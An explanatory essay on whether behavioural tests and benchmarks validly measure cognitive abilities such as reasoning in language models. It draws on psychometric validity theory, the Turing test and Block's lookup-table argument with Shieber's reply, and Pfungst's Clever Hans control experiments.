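# Validity of behavioural tests for cognitive abilities in artificial agents

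## What is a behavioural test of a cognitive ability, and what makes it valid?

A behavioural test of a cognitive ability uses performance on a set of tasks to infer how well a person, animal or machine reasons, remembers, plans or understands others. Psychologists have built such tests for people for more than a century, and in recent years researchers have given many of them, and many new ones, to artificial systems. An ability here means what a system can reliably do across a range of tasks when conditions are right and it tries. Solving every problem on a reasoning test would not settle whether a system is conscious.

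Most artificial systems that people now test in this way are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers set the program's internal numbers by training it on a very large body of text. To answer a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, the software picks a next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This picking, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Developers also fine-tune most models, which means training them further on a smaller, selected set of examples or ratings so that they answer questions and follow instructions instead of merely continuing text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Surrounding software passes the model's output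 to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back as new text, and lets the model choose the next step until the task is complete.

### From an answer to an ability

Analogical reasoning is the ability to see that a relation between one pair of things also holds between another pair. An imaginary test of this ability includes the question "Bird is to nest as bee is to what?", and a model answers "hive". The tester wants to conclude from this answer that the model can reason by analogy, and perhaps that it will do well at work that calls for analogies. Reaching that conclusion takes several inferences, each of which can fail separately.

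The tester first scores the answer, say 1 for "hive" and 0 for anything else. Even this step involves a choice, because a rule that accepts only the exact word would mark "a beehive" as wrong.

Next comes the step from the items on the test to all the items that might have been on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out this step for machine learning, where a benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. If $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an item, $y_i$ its correct answer and $\ell$ the error (here 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one), the observed error on $n$ items is

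$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

and the tester uses it to estimate the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over the whole population of such items. Three conditions together justify the estimate: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 analogies right. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. More items would narrow that range. They would not repair a failure of independence, which occurs whenever the model's training data contain the test items or close copies of them. Testers call this contamination, and an old chestnut about birds and nests is an obvious candidate.

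Even if all three conditions hold, the tester knows only roughly how often the model would answer this kind of item correctly, not how it reaches its answers. Because "hive" readily follows "bee", a system could get the item right while ignoring the bird and the nest. This would be a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without using the ability under test. That ability, analogical reasoning, is a construct, meaning an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

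The last inference is from the ability to behaviour in new situations, such as noticing that a fault in one machine resembles a fault in a quite different one. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the same structure in ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled images. Researchers have interpreted rising ImageNet scores as progress in image classification in general. This assumes that performance carries over to other image problems and that the benchmark represents what people mean by image classification. Sampling statistics cannot justify either assumption.

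### Reliability, and the kinds of evidence for validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when testers repeat the test or replace its items. Both checks are easy to run on a language model. A tester can run the hundred analogies again to see how much the total varies with sampling, or split them into two sets of fifty and compare the two scores across many models.

A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, and researchers often confuse the two, according to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019). A model that answered every analogy by word association, for example, would get much the same score each time without reasoning by analogy. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic statement of the concept, adds that close agreement among a test's items can even lower its validity.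 A hundred near-copies of the bee item would agree closely but cover only a small part of analogical reasoning.

The kinds of evidence for validity differ considerably in strength, and face validity is the weakest. It means only that a test looks right, as the bee item does because it has the form of an analogy. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. People came to trust it because its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it showed other regularities, such as melting points, more precisely than touch could. A theory of heat later explained why it worked.

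To give a test content validity, the tester defines the universe of relevant items and samples from it systematically. A fair sample of analogies would include causes and effects, parts and wholes, shapes, numbers and letter patterns, so a test limited to animals and their homes would be too narrow. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick calls this failing construct underrepresentation. He pairs it with an opposite failing, construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores. It can lower them, as when heavy reading demands hold back a student who knows the subject, or raise them, as in Messick's example of a reading test whose passage some readers already know well. A contaminated benchmark has the same problem as that reading test, on a far larger scale.

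Convergent and discriminant validity both rest on correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two measures rise and fall together. Scores on the analogy test should correlate with scores on a second analogy test written independently by other people, and probably with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent evidence). They should correlate much less with measures of things that the theory keeps apart from analogy, such as vocabulary size (discriminant evidence). The vocabulary check matters for verbal analogies because a system that has never encountered the word "hive" will fail the item however well it reasons.

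Criterion validity is the relation between the score and some outcome that the tester cares about in its own right. If analogy scores measure what they should, models with high scores ought to be better at, say, applying the solution of one engineering problem to another. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive validity when testers measure the outcome later, and concurrent validity when they measure both at about the same time. They also relay the point that if coaching raises pupils' schoolwork along with their test scores, the test may well be a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor one. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of analogy items is an extreme form of coaching, and any gain in its score raises the same question of whether the model has also improved outside the test.

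### Three accounts of construct validity

Three accounts of what this evidence is for have shaped the field, and they set rather different requirements for claiming, based on test scores, that a model can reason.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that relate constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and at least some of them must involve observations. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The scores might reflect proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. They also correlate 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

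Such findings can put rough bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, where the definition of creativity excludes knowledge. At least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variation is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 0.60², or 36 per cent, is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variation.

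On this account, anyone who claims that a model can reason must state in advance what reasoning should and should not correlate with, and then show that scores across many models fit that pattern. This is a lot of work, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations for doing it, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

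Messick argued that validity applies to a particular interpretation of test scores, for particular test-takers in a particular setting, rather than to the test itself. He included the consequences of acting on the scores in what needs to be justified. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane turned this idea into a procedure. The researcher writes out the claims as an argument, stating every inference and assumption, then judges whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt this approach for benchmarks and break it into steps. The researcher defines the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

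The claim "this model can reason" is too vague to pass the first of those steps, because it doesn't specify what the model can reason about or how anyone will use the claim. The claim that a model will solve four in five newly written verbal analogies needs little more than the sampling conditions, but the claim that it can decide which past court case resembles a present one would need evidence from legal material and some account of the consequences of its mistakes.

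Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, return to a simpler idea, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations alone cannot establish this. Shoe size and reading skill correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a valid measure of reading skill. Validation should therefore examine the process that leads from the attribute to the score. For the model's analogies, that means finding out whether "bird" and "nest" play any part in producing "hive". To say that a model can reason, a researcher would have to show that the model has something that amounts to a reasoning ability and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

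These positions can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose analogy scores correlate with everything they should, but someone then discovers that models give the same answers when the first pair of words is missing. Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the test invalid despite the correlations. Followers of Kane could keep the narrow claim about items of this kind and drop the wider one. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, the discovery does not fit the network, so the test, the theory of analogical reasoning, or both must change.

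### Freiesleben's case for the network

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks research on language models should start from Cronbach and Meehl. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he reaches this view largely by ruling out alternatives.

Freiesleben objects that nobody can yet meet the causal account's requirements. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond showing the behaviour people associate with reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which internal components of a model produce which outputs, have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but in his judgement no robust ones for anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could conclude that people should stop ascribing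 abilities to models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since such language helps people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead identify the ability with the behaviour itself. But good behaviour on one task does not cause good behaviour on another, so only a pattern of correlations would remain, which amounts to a network.

He argues, against Messick and Kane, that an account of warranted inferences does little to explain what the construct is. He notes that Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

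Freiesleben would have researchers draw the network before they write any test items. For reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognitive abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. One narrow task is continuing a number sequence, such as giving 21 after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted average for reasoning, and compare that average with other scores across many models. Reasoning should rise with working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short span, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest can happen, then either the benchmarks or the theory must be at fault,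 but the data don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers are only beginning to adopt checks that are standard in psychology.

One worry about the proposal is Borsboom's argument that psychological networks are too loose to single out any one construct. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy. This is true, and probably the best practical argument in the paper, but models still resemble one another in their training data and design. If larger models both reason better and have absorbed more of the published test items, contaminated benchmarks could correlate just as the theory predicts.

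The other worry is that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people. Applying it to machines assumes something like measurement invariance, the condition that equal levels of an ability give equal expected scores in different populations. It also assumes that the latent factors (unobserved variables inferred from correlations among many scores) in machines will correspond to those in people. Freiesleben defends the theory as a starting point, arguing that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so the technical meaning should start there, and that the network for models may later diverge from the human one.

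He also concedes that agreement between network and data does not meet Borsboom's standard. Such agreement should be one of the observable effects of a causal structure if one exists, and it gives people some justification for using psychological words about models even if none does. This seems about right, and it makes his proposal more convincing as advice on where to begin than as a full explanation of what produced "hive".

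### What benchmark designers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how much of this their developers do. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out articles that plainly did not fit, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked these by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

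Most of the benchmarks, 78.2 per cent, came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Reasoning was the target in 18.5 per cent of the benchmarks. In 12.3 per cent, the designers took items only from readily available datasets rather than sampling systematically.

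The most striking figure is that only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A leaderboard would rank a model that got 84 of 100 analogies right above the earlier model that got 80. But if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, which is larger than the 4-point difference itself.

Some evidence of construct validity was offered in 53.4 per cent of the articles. The reviewers counted even cases where designers only suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Fewer articles made stronger checks, with 35.2 per cent comparing the results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena and 32.4 per cent comparing models with people.

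These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and anything published after 2024. Still, the gap in statistical testing is so wide that it would probably remain even with considerable disagreement among coders.

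Bean and colleagues also examine in detail GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its designers presented it as a test of language models' informal reasoning. They attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the benchmark measures neither separately. The problems also require arithmetic, so weak arithmetic can lower a score. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did markedly worse on them, probably because the original problems were in the training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that people who interpret its scores as a measure of logical reasoning need to explain more clearly how the scores support that interpretation.

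## Can behaviour alone show that a system has an ability?

Turing (1950) proposed a test that avoided the construct of thinking altogether, five years before Cronbach and Meehl published their account of construct validity. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the game was played with a man and a woman. Most later writers simplify the game so that the interrogator only has to tell a computer from a person, and they call this version the Turing test.

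Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often suppose. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, not a pass mark, though judges in recent experiments have mistaken some language models for people. He thought a good performance would be enough but a poor one would prove little, since a machine might give itself away by thinking in a very unhuman way, just as slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a computer. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

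Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a candidate whose sonnet mentions a summer's day whether a spring day would have done as well. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that a winter's day would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Because each question depends on the previous answer, a candidate who had memorised a short list of replies would not get very far, though one with a sufficiently long list might.

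### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block built an argument on that possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. Before attacking Turing's idea, he improves it, starting with the human judge, who can take a simple program too seriously. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and returning stock replies. If someone typed "father", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Human judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like.

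Block therefore drops the judge and grants that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also allows for systems that could reply sensibly but don't, for example because they are pretending to be stupid. The improved proposal is that a system is intelligent if it has the ability to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block then argues against this proposal.

1. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous.
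2. In some of these conversations, everything that one party types is sensible. A large, clever team with enough time could in principle list them all, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three, and so on.
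4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything the interrogator typed for an hour, and a bigger list would do the same for any longer test of fixed length.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The ability to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Block supports it with the story of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His play is therefore no evidence of his own skill. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, a member of the team thought of it for that exact point in the conversation.

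One objection is that the intelligence of any machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, just as people are despite having had parents and teachers. He adds that the table would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by accident, because its processing is so elementary. He also doesn't require machines to think as people do. If Martians wrote for human journals and made films that people enjoyed, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their brains worked differently. He rules out one kind of process but doesn't say which kinds are sufficient for intelligence.

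*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine does have behavioural weaknesses. For instance, it could not discuss this morning's news, because the team wrote its replies earlier. Block answers that a person can be intelligent without knowing about current events, as Robinson Crusoe was after years on his island. This seems fair for an hour of conversation, but it shows how much his example depends on confining the machine to one task. If an ability is what a system can reliably do across a range of tasks, the machine has an ability to converse for an hour but no ability to reason, although an interrogator could understandably have inferred that it could reason.

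### Shieber's reply from size

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that a machine could conceivably pass a Turing test by looking up its answers in a table, so passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a pass can still be extremely good evidence that a system is not working from a table. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering a series of unpredictable questions, and the chance of being fooled shrinks with every round.

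The reasoning has two steps, and the first deals with luck. A monkey at a typewriter might type an hour of sensible replies, though it has no general ability to do so. Say that a system has the general ability if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a tester draws $k$ sequences at random from that whole space, then the probability that a system without the ability handles more than three quarters of them is less than

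$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. As with the benchmark error rates discussed earlier, the calculation assumes independent draws from one population.

The table would pass all of those rounds, so the second step concerns its size. It needs an entry for every sequence of words that an interrogator might type. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are $20{,}000^{100}$ possible strings of 100 words, or about $10^{430}$.

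Ordinary conversation needs far fewer entries than that, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Shieber relies on an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries about five bits per word. Roughly speaking, the preceding words leave the writer choosing among $2^5$, or 32, equally likely next words instead of 20,000. A hundred words then give $32^{100}$, or about $10^{150}$, sensible strings. Block used a lower figure, $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and called it utterly arbitrary.

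| Words typed by the interrogator | Any words from 20,000 | Sensible strings at five bits per word | Sensible strings on Block's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10^{86}$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | $10^{430}$ | $10^{150}$ | $10^{75}$ |
| 140 | $10^{602}$ | $10^{211}$ | $10^{105}$ |
| 280 | $10^{1204}$ | $10^{421}$ | $10^{210}$ |

Shieber compares such numbers with the amount of information that the accessible universe could hold. A deliberately generous estimate assumes one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume of space and gives $10^{200}$ bits. A stricter estimate, based on the principle that a region's surface area limits the information inside it, gives about $10^{120}$. At five bits per word, a table for 100 words of questions exceeds only the stricter limit, while a table for about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say, exceeds both.

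This result does not depend much on the details. On Block's lower figure, the interrogator would need about 280 words instead of 140. These figures count only the interrogator's words, because a table arranged as a branching tree needs only one reply at each point. The full conversation might be about twice as long. Shieber calculates that even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, 800 words would suffice, still less than five minutes' talk. His follow-up, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time information takes to travel from such a huge store. According to *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), his summary of that work, a memorising machine could pass a test lasting at most a few seconds.

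### What is left once nobody can build the table

Block anticipated the objection about his machine's size and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He seems right about this, and Shieber agrees. But Shieber's calculation matters more to someone who wants to know what an actual system can do, because it uses behaviour and a little physics to rule out a particular kind of inner process.

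The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a model's file takes up $10^{14}$ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. At five bits per word, a table of that size could cover every possible question only up to a length of about nine words. A model that replies sensibly to long, freely chosen questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It might still be combining memorised fragments, and the calculation does not show to what extent it does so.

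Block also thought that a machine with fewer stored conversations might do well enough if it used tricks like ELIZA's, because it would only have to match people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Shieber's first step would rule out that machine only if the interrogator sampled from the whole range of possible conversations. Real interrogators tend to ask common questions, which are also the ones a designer would prepare for.

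An extreme case is what Shieber calls the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. Someone reading the transcript could not tell it from an honest test. Block's point still matters in practice here, because most tests of language models are not open conversations. A lookup table for a test with a hundred fixed analogies needs only a hundred rows, and a contaminated model may well have something close to that.

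Shieber notes that a six-line program could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, just as a chess player can play two grandmasters by relaying their moves. Checking the program's size would not expose it, because it is tiny. Testers have to make sure that the system is not getting its answers from elsewhere, especially when an agent can search the web during the test.

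Shieber also says that he has answered only Block's argument. Some other process might be compact, pass every test and still not deserve to be called intelligent. Block proposed a few candidates, including a robot that computes what a particular person would say from a description of that person's psychology. Block later told Shieber that this part of his case claimed too much.

### Morgan's canon

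Animal psychologists have long followed Morgan's canon, a rule named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour. The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's movements. Applied to the bee and the nest, the canon would favour word association over analogical reasoning until some result required analogical reasoning to explain it.

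The rule needs a ranking of processes from lower to higher. According to *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation*, psychologists often regard conditioning and innate sequences, such as a herring gull chick's response to the red patch on its parent's beak, as simpler than causal reasoning, memory for past episodes or understanding other minds. Morgan thought of lower processes as those that come earlier in evolution and development. Language models are not part of that history, so it isn't obvious what "lower" means for them.

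Appealing to the "simpler" process does not settle the matter either, because a process can be simple to carry out and still need an enormous store of data. Two machines might both add five-digit numbers, one by looking up the answer among all 8.1 billion stored sums and the other by adding digit by digit and carrying. Looking up the answer is the simpler operation, but the instructions for carrying fit on a page, while the stored sums would fill a library. Block's table is an extreme case, with a trivial procedure and a store larger than the universe. Someone who applied the canon by simplicity of operation would have to prefer the table, which is absurd.

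Simple explanations have a statistical advantage. A hypothesis with many adjustable numbers can fit nearly any past results, so it often predicts new ones badly. But this argument is about the simplicity of the researcher's hypothesis, not of the mechanism inside the animal or model. For example, "it reasons by analogy" may be a simpler hypothesis than a long list of word associations, one for each item the model got right.

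*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* recommends a more modest use of simplicity, as a way to think of rival explanations but not to choose between them. This seems the best way to apply the canon to machines. Word association or a stored copy of the test could explain a good analogy score, and both are well worth considering, but a tester still has to find out whether either is true. The tester can't settle this by calling these explanations "lower" or by assuming that the model must reason because it answered like a person.

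### "Just a next-word predictor"

A simple training goal does not show that the resulting system is simple. Many people dismiss a language model's results on the grounds that it only predicts the next word and so cannot be reasoning. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with what the training produces. By the same reasoning, they argue, people would be "just next-child producers", since evolution selected for reproduction. Yet that selection led to brains that can do mathematics.

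To correctly continue the text "48,319 + 27,586 =", a model must give high probability to the digits of 75,905. It might do so by recalling that sum, by following a rough rule about the first and last digits, or by carrying. All three are next-word prediction. That term describes the form of the output and the main goal of training, but it doesn't distinguish between these processes, and arguments about ability depend on which one the model uses.

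Describing training as prediction alone also leaves out fine-tuning. Hussain and colleagues point out that fine-tuning often includes automatic rewards for correct answers, although prediction took up the vast majority of the data and computing in the training they discuss. They raise a similar complaint about the claim that a model is "just a machine". If cognition is human by definition, no evidence could count for or against cognition in a machine, and researchers who study animals gave up such definitions long ago.

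Hussain and colleagues object only to the use of "just" in place of an argument. They want critics who say that a model is merely repeating what it has memorised, for example, to show how far it relies on memory and explain why this disqualifies it, given that people often use memory on reasoning tasks too. They do not object to critics who document particular failures or offer a worked-out theory of why a system trained on text alone could not grasp meaning, and they do not argue that language models can think.

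Critics can make a stronger case by turning their slogan into a prediction. If a model depends heavily on familiar sequences, its success should fall when a task takes an unfamiliar form, even if the task is no harder. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, a forum post, notes that models write much better code in Python than in OCaml, a programming language that is far rarer in online text. This result fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence against any ability to program, since most human programmers are also worse in a language they have seldom seen. It is still the right kind of evidence, because it concerns how performance varies.

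### What looking inside can add

Behaviour on a given set of items is always compatible with more than one process. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Someone with the program in front of them could have done so easily. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity requires evidence about the process.

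Finding out how a language model reaches an answer is harder than reading a program. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and developers are now normally in this position. Asking the model how it got its answer does not solve the problem, because the explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what happened.

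Researchers can alter part of a model while it is working and see what changes. Suppose they suspect that one component does the carrying in five-digit sums. If they switch it off and the model gets sums wrong when they involve a carry, but still gets the others right and can still spell, this is much better evidence that the model carries than any number of correct sums. It also helps to show that the model is not just recalling the answers.

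Yet every part of that finding depends on behavioural tests. The researchers needed sums with and without a carry to learn what the component does, and a spelling test to check that they had not simply damaged the model. Without these comparisons, they would have had only numbers that rise and fall, with no reason to connect them with carrying. The component might also respond to any long string of digits, so the researchers would need to test the model on other strings, such as telephone numbers.

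Testers can also use internal evidence to choose what to test next. If the researchers had found stored answers instead of carrying, they would expect the model to fail on six-digit sums, which nobody would have had a particular reason to try while its five-digit scores were perfect. A failure would support their explanation of the mechanism, while a success would mean they had missed something, perhaps a second way the model gets the answer.

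Addition is easier to check for than reasoning because people know exactly what carrying involves. Looking inside a model could expose a lookup table, but there is no agreed description of reasoning to compare its workings with. Block could say only that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, and he wished he could say more. The Martian example also suggests that there may be many good ways to reason. For these reasons, and given Freiesleben's doubts about the causal account, most of the evidence for broad abilities still has to come from behaviour, particularly from tests on which rival processes would produce different answers.

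## If a system passes a test, how do we know it used the ability?

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, passed many tests of abilities he did not have, and psychologists later worked out how. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, spent about four years teaching him with a counting frame, wooden pins and reading cards, then showed him daily in a courtyard for free. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives examples of his answers. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, told the time to the minute, and spelled German words using a table in which each letter had a row and a place. When he heard a discord, he could tap the number of the note to leave out. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

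Many people suspected a trick, but Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, tested him over two days. They watched different parts of von Osten's body, such as his eyes and his right hand, and none of them saw a signal. In their report of 12 September, they ruled out tricks and the kinds of unintentional signs then familiar, and called for a proper investigation. They did not say that Hans could think, though many people took the report that way.

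Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that followed, between 13 October and 29 November. He tested Hans on the same kinds of question when the questioner knew the answer and when he didn't. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. In another test, the questioner always knew the answer, but Hans wore large blinders and could see him on only some trials.

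| Task | Correct without the suspected help | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral (questioner ignorant or informed) | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word (ignorant or informed) | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers (ignorant or informed) | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Tapping a number in blinders (questioner hidden or visible) | 6% of 35 | 89% of 56 |

Each comparison addressed a particular excuse for Hans's failures. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or stubbornness could not explain them. Von Osten's side also held that Hans could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. That would explain the first three rows just as well as a hidden signal would, but not the fourth, where the questioner knew the answer throughout. The discomfort of the blinders could not explain the fourth row either, because Hans wore them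 in both conditions.

The controls had to be tight to work. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and on 39 of 108 trials it was unclear whether Hans could see past them. Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans was right more than half the time with his eyes covered. In another series, Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner did not know. Hans's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four.

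Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. None of them knew they were doing it, and at first neither did Pfungst, who had been getting correct answers himself.

Pfungst then produced the behaviour deliberately. If he bent forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also tapped faster when Pfungst bent further. Von Osten had leaned further forward when he expected a long answer, which explained why Hans had seemed to hurry through large numbers as if he knew how far he had to go. Hans's remarkable ability was seeing small movements that a professional circus trainer had missed.

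### What a control condition does

A control condition is a version of a test on which the ability and a rival explanation predict different results. Pfungst used one when he tested the horse Hans with a questioner who didn't know the answer. A horse that could read numerals would still have got about 48 of the 49 questions right. Hans got about four, which is consistent with relying on cues from the questioner and getting a few right by luck when there were none.

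The value of such a test can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two explanations after a pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{ability})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{shortcut})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, and the second, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the result changes them. Suppose a system with the ability passes an ordinary item 90 per cent of the time, while a system using a shortcut passes it 80 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the ability by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Now suppose a variant of the item is no harder for a system with the ability, but a system using the shortcut passes it only 20 per cent of the time. A pass on the variant multiplies the odds by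 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

| | Ordinary item | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the ability | 90% | 90% |
| Pass rate with the shortcut | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio after a pass | 1.125 | 4.5 |
| Likelihood ratio after a fail | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Chance it has the ability after a pass, starting from 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Chance it has the ability after a fail, starting from 50% | 33% | 11% |

A tester would need thirteen passes in a row on independent ordinary items to get as much evidence as one pass on the variant provides. A long test could in principle distinguish a 90 per cent pass rate from an 80 per cent one, but only if the tester knew beforehand to expect those rates, and testers rarely do.

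A suitable variant of the bee and nest question is "Bird is to flock as bee is to what?" A model that uses the relation should answer "swarm", while one that relies on word association will answer "hive" again.

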